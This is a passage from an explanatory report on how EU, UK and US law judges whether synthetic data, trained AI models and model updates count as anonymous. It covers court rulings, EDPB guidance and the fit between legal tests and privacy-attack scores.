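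In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice accepted in *EDPS v SRB* that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on each one's means of identifying people. The case was a dispute between the EU's data protection supervisor and an EU agency that had passed on coded comments from the public. The court also held that the agency should have told the commenters who the recipient would be, whether or not that recipient could identify them.

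The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, included this in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. In one example, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. If the institute decides for itself how to use the excerpts, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on whether it could identify the patients. If it only processes them on the hospital's behalf, they are personal data for both, because the hospital can identify the patients.

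The beekeeper's hospital would therefore have an easier case if it sent synthetic notes to one institute than if it posted them online. The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone includes neighbours, colleagues, journalists and rogue employees. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would bother to try. A contract that forbids re-identification helps only when added to technical protection. If the institute is likely to pass the notes to someone who could identify the patients, the notes can count as personal data for the institute as well.

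The chance of identification doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant for every person in the dataset. The draft proposes three tests, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. A dataset that passes all three is anonymous, and one that fails any of them needs further analysis. The draft is not yet final, and public comments closed on 30 October, according to the EDPB.

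On the day it adopted this draft, the EDPB also suggested, in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), that companies consider using synthetic data instead of collecting personal data to train AI models. The two drafts are compatible if the synthetic data comes from a model that was never given data about the people concerned, as with Google's chat messages. Synthetic notes made from hospital files still have to pass the anonymity test, and making them is itself a use of personal data.

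### Trained models and their updates

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and if someone can get it out by reasonably likely means, the model is not anonymous. A model built to reproduce a particular person's voice is never anonymous. Other models need a case-by-case assessment, and they count as anonymous only if the risks of extracting personal data and of obtaining it through ordinary queries are both insignificant. A summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, lists membership inference among the attacks the assessment should consider.

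A generator fine-tuned on hospital notes would probably not pass regulators' tests easily if outsiders could query it, because attackers easily recognised planted records. Its synthetic notes might still pass, since they reveal less than the generator.

The same reasoning applies to model updates. An update computed from a few short notes is hard to call anonymous when the server can recover the notes word for word. A noisy sum of updates from 12,000 phones is much easier to call anonymous. If the server works on the hospitals' instructions, the EDPB's approach is to judge the updates from the hospitals' perspective. Each hospital can compare its own update with the notes behind it, so the hospitals would be wise to treat every update as personal data.

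### A proposed change that stalled

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, data would not be personal for an organisation just because somebody else could use it to identify a person. In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject this change, arguing that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and go beyond the court's rulings.

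The member states agreed, and on 21 October 2026 they adopted a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Their text would add wording on coded data and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it had not done by late October. The current definition applies until the institutions agree.

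### British and American tests

The UK kept the EU's basic definition of personal data after leaving. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. The intruder is assumed to be determined and reasonably competent, but to have no special skills or prior knowledge of the target. Language models have made such an intruder more capable, as Li showed with cheap attempts to name interviewees whose details had been redacted.

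HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, allows two methods of de-identifying records. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifiers, provided it doesn't know that the rest could identify the patient, or an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. Rijo (2026) remarks in *Explaining de-identification* that the purpose of de-identification is legal rather than technical. For example, the beekeeper's note with names, places and dates removed would probably satisfy the first method even though it still mentions the swarm in the church tower, which might identify the patient. A synthetic note would usually satisfy it more easily, but this is weak evidence that the note exposes no one. The second method requires an estimate of risk, which attacks and proofs can inform.

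### Legal tests and attack scores

The EDPB requires that the risk be insignificant for every person, so average scores such as AUC are a poor test of this. If an attack identifies ten of 10,000 patients with certainty, the dataset contains personal data about those ten people, even if the attack does badly on everyone else. The whole release then falls under the GDPR unless the hospital handles those patients' records separately.

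Membership attacks also don't test the legal standard, which is whether someone could single a person out from the release. Re-identification experiments come closer to testing this, but most targeted people who were easier to find than typical patients.

Differential privacy protects every person equally, as the legal test seems to require, if ε covers all of a person's data. The EDPB uses "record" for all the values known to relate to one individual, so the beekeeper's sixty notes are one record. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each note does not meet that standard. A small ε per person is in one respect stricter than the law, because it protects against an attacker who knows everyone else's data, and few real recipients know that much.

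A failed attack also becomes weaker legal evidence of anonymity over time. The EDPB expects organisations to consider foreseeable technology, and anonymous data becomes personal again if identification becomes likely enough. If a hospital posts synthetic notes today, a better model could identify a patient who keeps bees from them in five years. The hospital could not recall the copies by then, and anyone still using them would be handling personal data.
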